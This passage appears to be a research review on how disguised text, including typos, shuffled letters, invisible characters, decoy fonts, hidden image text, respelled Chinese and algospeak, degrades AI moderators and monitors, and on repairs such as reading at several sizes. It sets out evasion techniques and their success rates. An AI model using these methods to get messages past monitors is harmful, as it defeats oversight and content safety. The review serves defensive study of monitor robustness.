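Careless typing is much more common than deliberate scrambling and does less damage to each word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used a program that imitates real typing errors in 12 languages. For example, it replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't come from an altered figure.

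With one error for every ten words, the large Gemma models lost 3.7% of their score on average across tasks and languages, and the small ones lost 9.9%. The small and large Qwen models both lost 5.7%. The errors had a fairly small effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but a larger effect on maths. With 70 errors for every 100 words, the Qwen models' accuracy on maths problems fell from around 40% to 27%.

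Neither training the models to follow instructions nor giving them more solved examples made them more robust, though the training did raise their scores on normal text. At the lowest error rate, the Gemma models did slightly better in English than on normal text but lost 11.9% in Russian, and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. A monitor that reads misspelled English well may still miss misspelled messages in other languages.

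Realistic typing errors lowered maths scores less than random ones did. With 70 errors for every 100 words, one Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems when the errors were realistic and 12.0% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen similar errors in their training text. If so, models learn to read damaged text partly from examples of it, and unusual kinds of damage should remain harder for them.

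These models are all far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, so the losses probably overstate how much typing errors affect the best systems. But isolated failures continue. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering text, lists twelve plausible edits that each changed a model's answer to a wrong one. These examples were chosen, so they don't show how often this happens, but they show that an edit can mislead a model while leaving the text easy for people to understand.

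### Text that models read and people hardly can

The gap between people and machines has reversed for heavily scrambled text. This is the harmless sentence from the first table with all the letters of each word shuffled:

eTh rkabe dlos nvees vsleoa eforbe onno.

Someone who has seen the original may recognise the scrambled text, but most people would have to solve it one anagram at a time. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of maths problems scrambled this way, only 4 percentage points less than with normal spelling.

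Neither Cao and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues measured how well people read fully shuffled text. They judged that people find it very hard or impossible, and the reading experiments support that judgement. Swapping only the first two letters of some words slowed readers by more than a third, and full shuffling moves nearly every letter. A patient person could still decode much of such text, especially short and common words, so the models' clearest advantage is in speed and effort.

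This reversed gap is of little use to someone who wants to send people a harmful message. The chance that a message gets past a monitor and its reader understands it, *h*(1 − *d*), cannot exceed *h*. If only one reader in ten makes the effort to unscramble a message, its chance of success is at most 0.10 even with no monitor, which is no better than plain text against a monitor that catches 90% of it.

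Light scrambling keeps *h* high, but it is also the kind that models read best. GPT-4o solved 89.8% of problems when the inner letters of words were scrambled, compared with 91.8% normally. A strong model can therefore now read almost any change in letter order that people can read easily, although it may not flag what it reads. Small, cheap monitors can do much worse. The smallest Gemma model in the same test lost half its accuracy.

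The reversed gap, where models can read text that people can't, matters more when the message is meant for a machine. A person checking a document might skip a line that looks like gibberish but that a language model reads as an instruction.

### Exam questions that models misread

Exam setters want questions that students can read and models can't, so that students can't get the answers from a chatbot. Shuffled letters would be a bad choice because students would have much more trouble reading them than the best models would. Invisible characters leave the question looking the same, and Zhuo and colleagues proposed them for this purpose in an earlier version of their study.

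They tested the idea on programming problems from contests on Luogu, a Chinese website. The table gives the models' contest scores by the number of invisible characters after each visible one. All the models except DeepSeek-Chat reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 60.8 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 51.5 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
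| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 55.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 53.2 | 17.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The method nearly disabled the smaller Qwen3 model, but a student who wants to cheat can choose the best model available. DeepSeek-Reasoner kept two-thirds of its score with three invisible characters after each visible one. With one or two, it would have scored higher than DeepSeek-Chat did on unprotected text. The experiments with maths problems showed that telling a model about the invisible characters also helps it.

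A student doesn't need a strong model to defeat this protection. Retyping the question or photographing the screen removes the invisible characters, and a chatbot's developer can delete them automatically before the model reads the text. The alteration may also cause trouble for students who use screen readers, which read the stored characters rather than their appearance. The protection can't secure an exam, though it could stop someone who pastes a question into a weak model without checking the result.

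## Text in images that people read and models do not

Turning text into a picture removes invisible characters and other tricks that depend on how a computer stores text, but a monitor then has to read the picture. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that people could easily read some distorted text that vision-language models could hardly read.

### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model first cuts an image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector. A neural network called the vision encoder combines information from different patches. A smaller network, the projector, then converts the results into vectors that the language model can process alongside text tokens.

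Many models also merge patches to save computation. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the projector merges them in groups of four in the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families. If such a model cuts a 448 × 448 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, it gets 1,024 patches, which it merges into 256 tokens. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder or projector loses the difference between two letters, later reasoning can't recover it.

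Models read ordinary print well. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared seven models on the same content given as text and as pictures, and found only small differences when the pictures were pages from Wikipedia or scientific papers. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that pictures of text lowered accuracy on knowledge questions by 15.2% on average, but that large type and standard fonts nearly closed the gap between pictures and text. But the letters in ordinary print are complete and do not overlap, so a model can learn to recognise them without learning to separate overlapping letters or piece together broken ones.

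### Cut characters and overlaid words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both of these skills in *Visible Yet Unreadable*. For the first set of images, they cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined parts of different characters into new shapes. These idioms are fixed expressions, so a reader who makes out part of one can often guess the rest. For the second set, they split 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", into halves and drew the halves on top of each other, the first in red and the second in green.

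Even with the best of three prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 identified only 5.2% of the idioms, GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 5.0%, and the other six models less than 1%. Telling the models that each shape combined two characters helped only some of them. Qwen2-VL never got a whole idiom right but scored 24% on a measure of partial similarity, about what it would score by getting one character right in each answer.

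The models did somewhat better on the English words, but the highest score, by GPT-5, was only 20%. Results varied greatly from word to word. No model recognised "hardware", while the recognition rate for "keyboard" was 55.6%. The published rates for single words are all multiples of one eighteenth, which fits nine models with two prompts each, so "keyboard" was probably recognised in 10 of 18 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how badly the strokes collide.

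The English test may understate what the models could do. The more detailed prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", which doesn't match the overlaid words, and it didn't mention the colours. It also told the models to answer without explanation or thinking. A person can focus on the red letters and then the green ones, and a simple program could separate the two colours before a model read the words.

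Ten people, all native speakers of the language they read, scored 100% on both sets. It isn't clear whether ten people read each set or ten read both between them. A perfect score from so few readers doesn't rule out a sizeable minority who would struggle. If a quarter of all readers had trouble with these images, a random group of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). People who confuse red and green might well have trouble with the English words. There are also no reading times. Still, the gap between people and models is so large that it would remain even if the true human score were 70%.

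### Spatial frequency

Another way to disguise text in a picture is to overlay two messages, one in fine detail and the other in broad areas of light and dark. Spatial frequency measures how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Thin lines and sharp edges have high spatial frequencies, and soft shading has low ones.

Suppose that a row of eight pixels has these brightness values:

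70, 50, 70, 50, 30, 10, 30, 10.

The row contains a fine pattern, in which the values alternate by 20, and a coarse one, in which the average drops from 60 to 20 halfway along. Averaging each group of four pixels shrinks the row to two pixels, 60 and 20, which removes the fine pattern and keeps the coarse one. Blurring has much the same effect, and so does stepping back or squinting, because the eye can no longer resolve the fine detail.

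Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, released in July 2026, applies this idea to typed text. Each letter of the real message is a patch of soft shading with the thin outline of a different letter on top. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes a demonstration in which people were meant to read "sleep early" in an image, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 both answered "binge shows", the text in the outlines.

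The font hides a message only in pictures. A document or web page still stores the typed characters, so a monitor that reads the file instead of a screenshot gets the real message.

### DecoyBench

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used the font to make DecoyBench, a set of 300 images. Each combines two English texts with the same number of words and letters, about four words and 17 characters on average. Six models and ten people read the images at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64. The table gives the percentage of texts they transcribed perfectly. The models' figures are from tests with detailed instructions, which described both layers and told the models to ignore the outlines when reading the shading.

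| Reader | Outlined text, large image | Shaded text, large image | Outlined text, small image | Shaded text, small image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
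| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

The models could read the shaded letters, but not while the outlines were visible. When told that there were two texts, the Gemini models usually gave two, but the second was nearly always wrong. Sometimes a model got a few of the shaded letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often it produced a phrase unrelated to the real one. When asked simply to transcribe all the text, the six models read none of the shaded texts in the large images and between 93.7% and 100% of those in the small ones.

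The human figures come from only two readers per image, and several conditions favoured them. They had no time limit and could view the screen from any distance, so they could blur the outlines by leaning back. They were also told that there might be more than one text. Most importantly, the same people saw the images at both sizes, and İncidelen and colleagues don't give the order. Anyone who had read the shaded text in the small version first would easily find it in the large one.

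The 96.3% is good evidence that people can read the shaded text when they look for it, but someone scrolling past may be much less likely to read it. Some people who commented on ray__'s post *Decoy Font*, on the forum Hacker News, had trouble seeing the shaded message. One read the outlines with reading glasses on and the shading with them off.

The six models are smaller or mid-range for their families. Forum comments suggest that stronger models do better, at least with a hint. When one user told three chatbots that there was a second hidden text, GPT-5.6 read it, Gemini read part of it and Claude read none. Other users got GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to read the shaded message. These are anecdotes about a few demonstration images, and the chatbots may have used software to enlarge or blur them. There seem to be no published results for newer flagship models on DecoyBench or on the images from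 *Visible Yet Unreadable*.

### Reading at several sizes

A monitor could read each image twice, once at full size and once at 64 by 64 pixels. Suppose that it flags every harmful text it can read, and that people can read 96.3% of the shaded texts in DecoyBench. The best model read 1% at full size, so a message would have about a 95% chance (0.963 × 0.99) of getting past the monitor and being understood by its reader. Adding the small copy would reduce that to about 6%, even with the model that scored only 93.7% on small images. The small copy has one sixty-fourth as many pixels as the full-size image, but reading it separately means running the model again.

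Shrinking also helps with words hidden in pictures of ordinary scenes. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to build words and objects into the light and dark areas of landscapes and streets. When asked directly, none of 11 models read more than 1.8% of the hidden words. Asking whether a particular word was present raised the best score only to 5.4%. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels let the models read 91% to 100% of the words. Changing the brightness or contrast almost never helped.

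Showing a model one small copy of an image isn't always enough for it to recognise the hidden content. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) tested a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, on the same images. The model recognised 17.0% of the hidden content at full size and only 2.7% at 64 pixels. It reached 98.2% with seven different versions of each image, though an image apparently counted as read if any of the seven answers was right. A monitor could use a similar rule, but it would produce more false positives.

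*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on 3,000 images containing hidden four-letter strings, half real words and half invented. The table gives the percentage of strings that Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, read correctly at three settings of the image generator. A higher setting makes the hidden string stand out more.

| What the model received | Setting 1.0 | Setting 1.5 | Setting 2.0 |
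| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original image | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| One copy, 40 pixels wide | 9.1 | 68.8 | 82.9 |
| The original and three blurred copies | 17.6 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| The hidden layer, as recovered by a trained network | 28.3 | 75.1 | 81.5 |

Several sizes worked better than one, but nothing worked well on the faintest strings. People may not be able to read those strings either. Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of generator, found that people couldn't see the hidden content at settings below 1.2. If that also holds for these images, most of the strings in the first column are useless to a writer who wants people to read them.

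The trained network in the last row added only 5.3% to the time taken to read an image directly. However, it had learned from images made with one hiding tool and did badly on images from some others. On hidden shapes made with one unfamiliar tool, it led to the right answer 4.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the original image and three blurred copies.

The background also affects how well models read hidden text. *SMSP* (2026) introduced the method with several blurred copies and tested it on six models. With it, the models recognised 93% to 100% of hidden characters on the simplest backgrounds, 59% to 89% on noisy ones, and 42% to 82% on those with meaningful content of their own.

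Reading at several sizes probably wouldn't help with the images from *Visible Yet Unreadable*. Both parts of a cut character and both halves of an overlaid word have equally sharp lines, so shrinking the image blurs them together. A repair for the overlaid words has to separate colours, while one for the cut characters has to work out which parts belong together. Each repair covers only some kinds of alteration, as normalisation does for stored text.

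### Is it a structural limit?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the failures come from how models are built. In their view, people read by dividing writing into parts and recombining them using rules they know, while models rely on general visual features. They suggest that larger models and more data may not be enough, and that models need built-in ways to separate and combine the parts of characters.

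Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of the argument in *Position*. They tested 15 models on 490 images, including hidden text, distorted three-dimensional letters and fused Chinese characters, and nearly all the scores were zero. No model got more than one of the 40 fused-character images right. They argue that the encoder and projector keep what is easy to put into words, such as "a cat on a table", and discard fine spatial detail. If two images with different right answers end up as the same vector, the language model must give both the same answer and so gets at least one wrong.

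That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that current designs must lose the details needed for reading. Gao and colleagues themselves retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL and tested it again:

| Part retrained | Hidden text | Three-dimensional letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% |

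The retrained encoder passed its output through the same projector to the same language model, so those parts can carry the information. The design could read these images, but the original encoder had not learned to. This is strong evidence against the claim that such information inevitably disappears on its way to the language model.

Gao and colleagues reply that the improvement didn't carry over to tasks in a different visual style, so the encoder had probably memorised particular patterns. Similarly, training text classifiers on one kind of alteration gave little protection against others. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can fix the problem by adding examples of each new trick. The retraining results also leave out fused characters, the images most like the cut idioms.

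The failure on DecoyBench seems to be of a different kind, because the same models read nearly all the shaded texts after shrinking, with no retraining. They had already learned to recognise the letters, but the outlines somehow kept them from doing so. Gavrikov and colleagues found a milder effect with pictures of objects. They combined the coarse pattern of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked which of 16 labels fitted best. People chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time, though their choices depend on the picture's size and distance, and no model chose it more than 61.0% of the time. The models therefore don't ignore coarse patterns in general, and their near-total failure on DecoyBench may be due more to the outlines forming readable words of their own.

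Prompts written to direct four of the models to the coarse object raised their rates to only 57–68%. Gavrikov and colleagues then kept two of these models unchanged and added 32 learned vectors to the image patches. These two then chose the coarse object about 99% of the time, including for kinds of objects not covered in training. The unchanged networks could use coarse patterns almost perfectly, but ordinary instructions did not make them do so reliably. Vectors learned for one purpose work only for that purpose, and nobody has reported trying them on text.

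There is less evidence on the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL scored close to zero with both 7 and 72 billion parameters. If the two versions have similar vision encoders, as is common within a model family, this shows only that a larger language model doesn't help, which the retraining experiment also suggests. Gavrikov and colleagues found that larger models more reliably followed prompts about what to look at, but that their preference for coarse or fine patterns changed little with size.

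Newer models have improved on many other tasks that earlier models failed. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students collected questions in October 2025 that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 83% of the text questions and 67% of those with images. Some of that is probably luck, since a model may answer a question correctly on a second try. Santelmo and colleagues still found substantial gains between generations of the same model families, though performance on questions about images lagged behind.

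Current models can read the shaded texts in DecoyBench after shrinking alone, so those texts don't show a structural limit. Cut and fused characters might show one, since no published repair or retraining result shows that a model can read them. However, the models that failed on them date from 2025 or earlier.

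## Language models as moderators of altered text

A language model can read an altered message correctly and still let it through. Most of the experiments with scrambled letters asked models to restore text or solve maths problems, so they measured reading. A moderator also has to decide whether the message breaks a rule, usually without being told that the spelling is unusual.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test of both steps. It tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on moderating Chinese text.

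### One message in four versions

The test uses 980 texts from three earlier collections of Chinese online writing. Each text has one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, "abusive" texts attack someone for other reasons, and "benign" texts do neither. "Context-dependent" texts are too unclear to classify. Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful.

Wang and colleagues altered the characters in two ways. Decomposition writes the parts of a character side by side, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces a character with similar shapes from other writing systems, such as the Japanese カロ for 加.

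They also marked the words in each text that decide its label. An English equivalent would be a program that sorts restaurant reviews into complaints and praise, where "cold" and "rude" are the decisive words here:

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. |
| Decisive words altered | The soup was c0ld and the waiter was rud3. |
| Context altered | Th3 s0up w4s cold 4nd th3 w4it3r w4s rude. |
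| Both altered | Th3 s0up w4s c0ld 4nd th3 w4it3r w4s rud3. |

Altering the decisive words should do more damage than altering the context if a model mainly fails to recover the words that matter, but about the same damage if odd-looking writing confuses it in general. The comparison is stricter in a smaller set of 157 texts, where the decisive words and the context have the same number of characters that can be changed.

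Each verdict on an altered text is paired with the same model's verdict on the original under the same conditions. There are 176,916 such pairs, but they all come from the same 980 texts.

### How the verdicts changed

Altering the texts raised the models' false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and their false positive rate by 4.7 points. The models kept 75.7% of their correct verdicts on the original texts.

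| What was altered | Fall in accuracy, in points | Correct verdicts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Context | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All versions together | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Altering the decisive words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the context. False negatives rose by 12.5 points when both changed, which implies an average rise of about 3 points when only one did. False positives rose by similar amounts whichever part changed, so unusual characters also made the models more likely to flag harmless text, even when the decisive words were intact.

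In the results for the four labels, about 50 of every 100 verdicts were right on the original text. Alteration turned roughly 12 of those wrong and about 7 wrong ones right, leaving 45 right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 5 points, even though 24.3% of the correct verdicts were lost. Some of the 12 probably reflect ordinary inconsistency in borderline cases, so the 24.3% overstates how often altered characters caused a model to err.

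The models differed greatly. The next table shows the share of correct verdicts that some of them kept on the stricter set, with text input and both parts altered. The last column shows the effect of warning the model that the writing might be disguised.

| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script | Cross-script, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
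| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% |

Size doesn't explain the ranking. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, and a newer 35-billion-parameter model from the same family kept 82.0% and 66.3%. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 texts, so small differences mean little, but the difference between Gemini and the rest is far too large to be chance. At least one 2026 model had nearly closed the gap for this kind of alteration.

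### What people did in the same study

The evidence about human readers is narrow. The two annotators who recovered 99.13% of the altered characters saw them one at a time, and they did not judge in that test whether any message was harmful. The perfect score on forms that used other scripts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were of this kind.

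People also disagreed about the labels. When two annotators independently labelled all 980 original texts, their agreement was 0.333 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a subset of 100 texts it was 0.462. They agreed much more on which characters were decisive. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the whole collection and settled the disputes under written guidelines, but a model's label that differs from the final one may still match what one of the annotators chose.

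Disputed labels affect the absolute scores most. On the original texts, the models chose the right label for 89.4% of benign texts but only 51.2% of hostile ones, 29.6% of abusive ones and 5.9% of context-dependent ones. Some of these errors, such as calling a hostile text abusive, are harmless to a moderator. Disputed labels affect the paired comparison much less, because the original and altered versions of a text have the same label.

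### Which step goes wrong

Wang and colleagues sorted the models' responses by the first step at which they departed from the reference answer:

| First departure | Share of responses | Range with looser and stricter matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 24.8% | 16.7–33.8% |
| Recovery | 12.0% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Judgement | 32.8% | 26.5–38.9% |
| None | 30.4% | 25.1–34.8% |

Judgement is the largest source of error on the altered texts, but the models also misjudged half of the originals. The judgement errors are therefore weak evidence that the models mostly understood the altered texts. A better measure of the effect of alteration is how often the verdict was right when the model recovered the message, compared with when it didn't.

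Based on the published figures, 63.2% of responses (32.8 + 30.4) had no mismatch in reading or recovery. Of those, 48% had the right verdict, almost the 50% that models achieved on the original text. Overall accuracy on altered text was about 45%, so about 15% of all responses had the right verdict despite a mismatch. That is about 40% of the responses with a mismatch.

Models were 48% accurate when they recovered the wording and 40% accurate when they did not. The difference hardly changes with looser or stricter matching. This may be partly because some texts are easier at every step, but the difference suggests that alteration does most of its damage before the model judges the text. Once a model has the right words, it judges them about as accurately as it judges plain text.

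The same pattern appears within a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the stricter set, its verdicts matched the labels 67.2% of the time on original texts and 66.9% with both parts decomposed, so reading the decomposed texts better could not have improved its verdicts much.

Scores based only on a model's verdicts can mislead, because the model can flag a message for the wrong reason or guess correctly from the words it recognized. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a test of respelled Chinese, describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly called a sentence offensive, but only after mistaking part of it for a reference to domestic violence.

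### Warnings and pictures

Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only slightly on average. With text input and the warning, the models kept 84.6% of their correct verdicts on decomposed text, up 1 percentage point, and 77.6% on cross-script text, up 1.4 points. GPT-5.5 gained 10 points in the hardest condition and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly 5, so developers would have to test the warning on each model they use.

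With text input, the warning produced the largest gain for Intern-S1-Pro. When both parts were decomposed, the model kept 75.8% of its correct verdicts with the warning, compared with 51.9% without it. When both parts were altered, instructions with worked examples of altered characters helped the two Intern models less, on average, than the general warning did.

Showing models a picture of the text changed which alteration was harder. For the ten models that accept images, pictures raised the share of correct verdicts kept from about 76% to 81% on cross-script text but lowered it from about 83% to 78% on decomposed text. Pictures did not improve the average across the two alterations.

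The pattern makes sense because the Japanese カ and the Chinese 力 are unrelated code points in text input but look nearly the same in a picture. Decomposition, by contrast, uses ordinary Chinese characters that a model can already process as text, so a picture only adds a chance of misreading them.

When annotators compared 200 pairs of altered texts, they preferred the cross-script version in 148 pairs and the decomposed version in 20, and were undecided on the rest. These preferences match the results for pictures, but models handled the cross-script version worse than the decomposed one as text.

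### Respelling by sound

Mandarin has many characters for each syllable, so Chinese writers can also disguise a word by replacing its characters with others that sound the same or nearly the same. In one harmless example, 我不李姐 (literally "I not Miss Li") means "I don't understand" because 李姐 (*li jie*) sounds like 理解 ("understand").

Respelling differs from the alterations in *SinoGlyphBench* because the respelled text can consist entirely of ordinary characters in their ordinary shapes. Normalisation then has nothing to correct, and a picture of the text adds no information.

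Xiao and colleagues took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters with others that sound alike. They found that higher shares made the sentences hard to understand. In another version they used emoji. They scored the monitors by macro-F1:

| Monitor | Original | Respelled by sound | With emoji |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
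| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

GPT-4o's score fell more than the BERT classifier's on respelled text, by 0.069 against 0.043, but GPT-4o started from a higher score. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and BERT lost a third of its lead over that level, while GPT-4o lost just under a quarter. GPT-4o also scored higher on the respelled sentences than BERT did on the originals.

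The published score for a simple word list fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The second figure is probably not a macro-F1, because a list that flagged nothing would have a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on a balanced set. Still, one would expect a very low score from a program that compares strings.

Results also depended on the instructions. With instructions in Chinese, emoji cost GPT-4o 0.042. With instructions in English they cost it 0.143.

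Real respellings seem to be harder than these generated ones. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from the Chinese social network RedNote. Half were offensive and half harmless, and all contained real respellings. Most real respellings only approximate the sound of the original, whereas programs that generate them tend to choose close matches.

| Model | Offensive comments missed, of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, of 250 |
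| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 157 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, given the pronunciation | 125 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 119 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5, told to reason step by step | 149 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, given the pronunciation | 105 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 |

The best F1 score was 0.672, from o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. A program that flagged every comment would score 0.667, but F1 overstates how well that strategy works. o3-mini classified 73.4% of comments correctly, compared with 50% for flagging everything, though it still missed 46% of the offensive comments.

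Telling the other models to reason step by step made them miss more. They reasoned about the literal meaning. GPT-4o, for example, analysed one insult as an ordinary statement about a building and wrote that it had found no homophones. But in the maths experiments with invisible characters, models did better when they first wrote out the clean text. Extra steps seem to help when one of them recovers the message, but otherwise they can reinforce a misreading.

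Giving the model the text in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, did help. Xiao and colleagues had concluded that pinyin made matters worse, but in their own table it raised GPT-4o's score on respelled sentences from 0.727 to 0.741, while lowering its score on the originals from 0.796 to 0.763. In both studies, then, pronunciation helped with disguised text, at least for this model. Testing on the RedNote comments could not show the drop on plain text because all of them contained respellings.

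A monitor that matched words by sound alone would raise many false alarms. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) uses a table of homophones to find disguised words and notes that the problem is worst for one-character offensive words, because every character with the same sound matches. It also mentions a disguised spelling that has become more common on social media than the word it stands for. Such a spelling hardly hides the word from models, which will have seen it many times in training.

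Unusually, people did the same task as the models in this study. Three trained native speakers judged the respelled comments, and their agreement was 0.815 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. But the speakers knew that every comment contained a respelling, and Guo and colleagues had removed comments that were unclear without more context. The speakers' judgments were also used as the correct answers, so the study has no separate accuracy figure for people.

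### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people change to avoid automated moderation but that others can still understand. Much of it is legitimate. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who respell words such as "lesbian" or "dead" because they fear the platform will suppress their posts. Others change their wording so that only certain people will understand.

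Coded language is also common in more harmful material. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai had recommended to teenagers. At least 11.05% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) make the clearest attempt to measure recovery and flagging separately, in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 sentences of false medical information and altered up to five of the most important words in each, using seven methods. Seven models then judged whether each sentence was misinformation and, as a separate task, restored the altered words. In the paper's formal account, a writer of altered text tries to maximise the equivalent of *h*(1 − *d*).

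They estimated how many altered words it took for a model to fail on more than half of the sentences. With code words, the estimates were 0.5 to 1.2 words for recovery and 1.7 to 3.7 words for flagging. All seven models kept flagging sentences after they could no longer recover the meaning of the code words, presumably because the remaining words provided enough evidence. With emoji, recovery also failed before flagging in every model.

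Conversely, when one method respelled words as other real words, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast could restore them throughout the tested range but stopped flagging most of the sentences after three or four changes. The models had instructions to reconstruct altered words in the recovery task but not when moderating, and a wrong but real word gives little sign that anything needs restoring.

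Simple respelling, such as replacing letters with digits, hardly affected how often the models flagged sentences. Most models still flagged more than half of the sentences with five altered words.

Fillies and colleagues conclude that models use partly different signals to detect a message and to understand it. One of their arguments is weak. They say that models "reliably detected" emoji because six of seven gave a significant result, but the test was for a decline in detection as alteration increased. The thresholds above are better evidence. The study is small and has no human readers, so its figures for understanding describe models to which the researchers' code words were new. A community that uses a code every day would have a much higher *h*.

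### Words that only a group understands

A reader can decode a respelled word by knowing the language, but has to know the speakers to understand that they say "the library" to mean "the pub". The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose work Fillies and colleagues draw on, calls speakers' shared knowledge their common ground. It grows as they talk to each other, so someone who missed those conversations lacks the evidence to decode the phrase, however well they read.

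Dog whistles, a political form of this, are expressions that sound innocent to most people but have a second, usually hostile meaning for some. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave four models and 62 online workers 100 texts, half with dog whistles, and asked them to say whether a text contained one, pick it out, and define it.

| Reader | Spotted it | Picked it out | Defined it |
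| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini, with examples | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Every model was more accurate than the workers, even though the workers chose terms and definitions from a list. But the workers were a sample of the public, and the audience the expressions were meant for would presumably have done far better. Kruk and colleagues did not test experts or compare communities.

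Both people and models did worse as the task moved from spotting dog whistles to defining them. A model could correctly detect that a text contained a dog whistle but attribute it to some other provocative phrase. Similarly, models in *SinoGlyphBench* reached the right verdict on some texts they had misread.

Models do much better if someone tells them the hidden meaning. GPT-4 was given a definition and about ten sentences, and had to separate coded uses from ordinary ones. When the researchers kept only answers that stayed the same over repeated attempts, up to 96.2% of the uses it labeled as coded were correct, though it missed more coded uses. They used this method to collect 16,550 examples from Reddit and the US Congress. In a check of 400 examples, 85.3% were correct. Some of the errors were coded uses with a meaning that was missing from the glossary, so even a good glossary goes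 out of date.

Extremist forums go further and build whole vocabularies. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They had Llama 3.3 define terms from both, and experts in the rhetoric of these groups checked the definitions.

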